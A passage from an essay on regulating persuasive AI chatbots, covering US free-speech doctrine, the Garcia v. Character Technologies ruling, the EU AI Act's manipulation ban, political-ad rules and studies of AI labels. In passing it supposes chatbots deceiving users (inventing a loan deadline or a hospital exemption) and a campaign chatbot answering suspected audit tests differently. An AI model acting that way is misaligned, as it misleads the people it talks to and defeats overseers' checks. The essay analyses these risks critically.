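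The argument from listeners' rights is strongest when people know what they are listening to. Someone who reads Aristotle has chosen the book knowing who wrote it. A voter who asks a chatbot about bus times has an interest in getting an honest answer, but it is less clear that she has an interest in hearing a political argument that a sponsor has hidden in it. Her rights as a listener may even support a law requiring the chatbot to disclose who is paying.

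In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Cass Sunstein also looks to the rights of human readers and listeners, and stresses the differences between kinds of restriction. A ban on chatbots that support the congestion charge would suppress one viewpoint, and courts would almost certainly strike it down. A ban on discussing road pricing at all would single out a subject, which is also hard to justify. A limit on how many words a chatbot can send per minute would apply whatever the chatbot said, and courts treat such rules more leniently.

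A limit of that kind might also work, since Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot lost its lead over coached debaters when they restricted its replies to human length and speed. But a word limit would also apply to someone who wanted a long explanation of her tax bill. In *Meyer*, the Court objected to Colorado's law partly because it reduced the total amount of political speech.

Peter Salib, another legal scholar, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when an AI produces output. A video game conveys what its makers wanted to convey, but in his view a general-purpose model is different because it can produce almost any opinion, including many that its makers have never considered and would reject. The output isn't the user's speech either, just as another person's answer to a question isn't the speech of whoever asked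 it. Salib would still give AI some protection as a tool that helps people speak and listen, but less than speech itself receives.

Salib's argument is strongest for a general assistant and weakest for a chatbot deliberately used to persuade. A campaign that tells a chatbot to defend the congestion charge has a definite message, even if it doesn't choose each sentence, just as it doesn't choose each sentence a canvasser says. This is a problem for people who want to regulate AI persuasion, because the more deliberately someone uses a chatbot to persuade, the more clearly the output is that person's speech. At the Washington panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position that allows for this, arguing that some of what developers do is expressive, much of it is not, and the hard part is telling them apart.

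The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that his conversations with one of the characters caused his death. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, comparing its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games.

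Judge Anne Conway refused, writing in passages quoted by Courthouse News that Character.AI had to explain how it resembled media that the First Amendment protects, not merely show that it did, and why words strung together by a language model are speech. Some reports concluded that she had ruled that chatbot output is not speech, but *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that she was only "not prepared" to hold that it is speech "at this stage". She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the output.

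FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a legal brief that the judge had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the decision. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed it, and other judges don't have to follow it. Even if it were binding, it would be a weak guide to cases about political or commercial persuasion, because it concerned a child's death.

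In another case, a widow is suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she disputes the company's First Amendment defence.

In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling, describes it as protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. That distinction would be hard to apply to a chatbot. A social network recommends posts written by other people, whereas a chatbot that mentions hospital exemptions selects the point and writes the sentence in a single step.

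### The European approach

European lawmakers have put more weight on what a system does to the person who uses it. The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation by AI in commerce and politics alike, but only when all of these conditions are met:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
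- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that invents a deadline to push a pensioner into a ruinous loan would probably meet all four. If it used the same trick to sell her a slightly more expensive kettle, the harm would be too small to qualify. A separate ban covers systems that cause similar harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It reflects the same concern about vulnerable listeners as *Ohralik*, but applies to any AI system rather than one profession.

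The conditions are harder to apply to campaigns. A chatbot that invents a hospital exemption is deceptive, but it is unclear whether one mistaken vote counts as significant harm, or whether a regulator should add up the votes of everyone the chatbot misled. A chatbot that gives a voter 37 true claims in 15 minutes would probably be lawful. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. The AI Act also classes as high-risk those systems intended to influence how people vote, which brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping rather than a ban.

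Under the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, anyone who targets online political advertisements may use only personal data collected from the person concerned, and only with her explicit consent to that use. The regulation bans profiling people with sensitive data, such as their political opinions, even if they consent.

These rules suit microtargeting, but they apply less clearly to a chatbot that learns about a voter by talking to her. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement only to particular people. On one reading, a chatbot that talks to anyone who visits a campaign's website isn't targeting anybody, however closely it adapts its arguments. On another, each reply is a political message addressed to one person on the basis of opinions she has just typed, so answering her objections might be illegal.

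The first reading would leave adaptive persuasion largely outside the targeting rules, and the second might ban it by accident. Experiments also suggest that targeting, which the rules restrict, adds little persuasive power. But the rules also protect privacy and help opponents and voters find out who is trying to influence whom.

European judges give governments more room to make such rules. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that broadcasting has an especially immediate and powerful effect, and noted that the campaigners could use other media. The US Supreme Court had rejected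 a similar argument about other media in *Meyer*. A European government could therefore defend limits on campaign chatbots partly by showing that chatbots influence people more than leaflets do, although the close vote makes *Animal Defenders* a weak precedent.

### What disclosure can do

Requiring AI to identify itself restricts speech less than a ban does, and both American and European lawmakers have tried it. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious.

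Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether AI labels protect people from persuasion. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the message came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about its source. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale.

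| Comparison | Difference in persuasion | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | 0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |

The labels had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain this result. The comparison with unlabeled messages matters most for policy, since human writing would normally carry no label. A label might still have a small effect, but given these data, it probably didn't remove more than about a fifth of the messages' influence. Older people were about 3 points less persuaded by messages labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written.

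The study has limits that matter for chatbots. It used fixed messages whose factual errors the researchers had corrected, on policies that few people have strong opinions about. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of people's distrust, and the results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024. But the finding is consistent with the experiment in which a chatbot debunked conspiracy theories about as well when people thought a human was writing. Tomaino's results suggest that a label might even backfire, since people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

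Some disclosures do weaken persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by about a quarter. People seem to care more about whose side a persuader is on than whether it is a machine. The government could require a label naming the sponsor of a campaign's chatbot, but it could not fairly tell every voter that the chatbot is against her. Her own party can tell her that, and the First Amendment protects its right to do so. This counterspeech doesn't require access to the conversation because it attacks the speaker rather than the claims, but unfortunately it may work even when the accusation is unfair.

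American courts would probably accept a rule that campaign chatbots must name their sponsor. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government require political advertisements to say who paid for them. In 1995 the Court had struck down an Ohio law under which officials fined Margaret McIntyre for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax, but a campaign that runs a chatbot looks more like a paid advertiser than an individual handing out leaflets.

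Labels inform the person in the conversation, but Brandeis's remedy also needs someone outside the conversation to reply. The EU regulation provides for a public archive of online political advertisements, which lets journalists and rival campaigns see what voters were shown. In *Shapero*, the Court similarly said that lawyers could file their letters with a state agency. Filing is easy for a static message, but a chatbot has no single text to file, and an archive of its conversations would expose what voters had told it about their health, money and politics.

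A campaign could instead file the chatbot's instructions and let approved researchers question it as if they were voters. Neither would be enough alone, since instructions don't determine what a model will say, and a campaign could make its chatbot respond differently to suspected tests. A random sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed, would be harder to fake. American campaigns would object that nobody makes them publish their canvassers' scripts, and a court might agree. If such a system survived in court, opponents could find out which arguments the chatbot used most and answer them in public, but they still couldn't reach the particular voters who had heard them.
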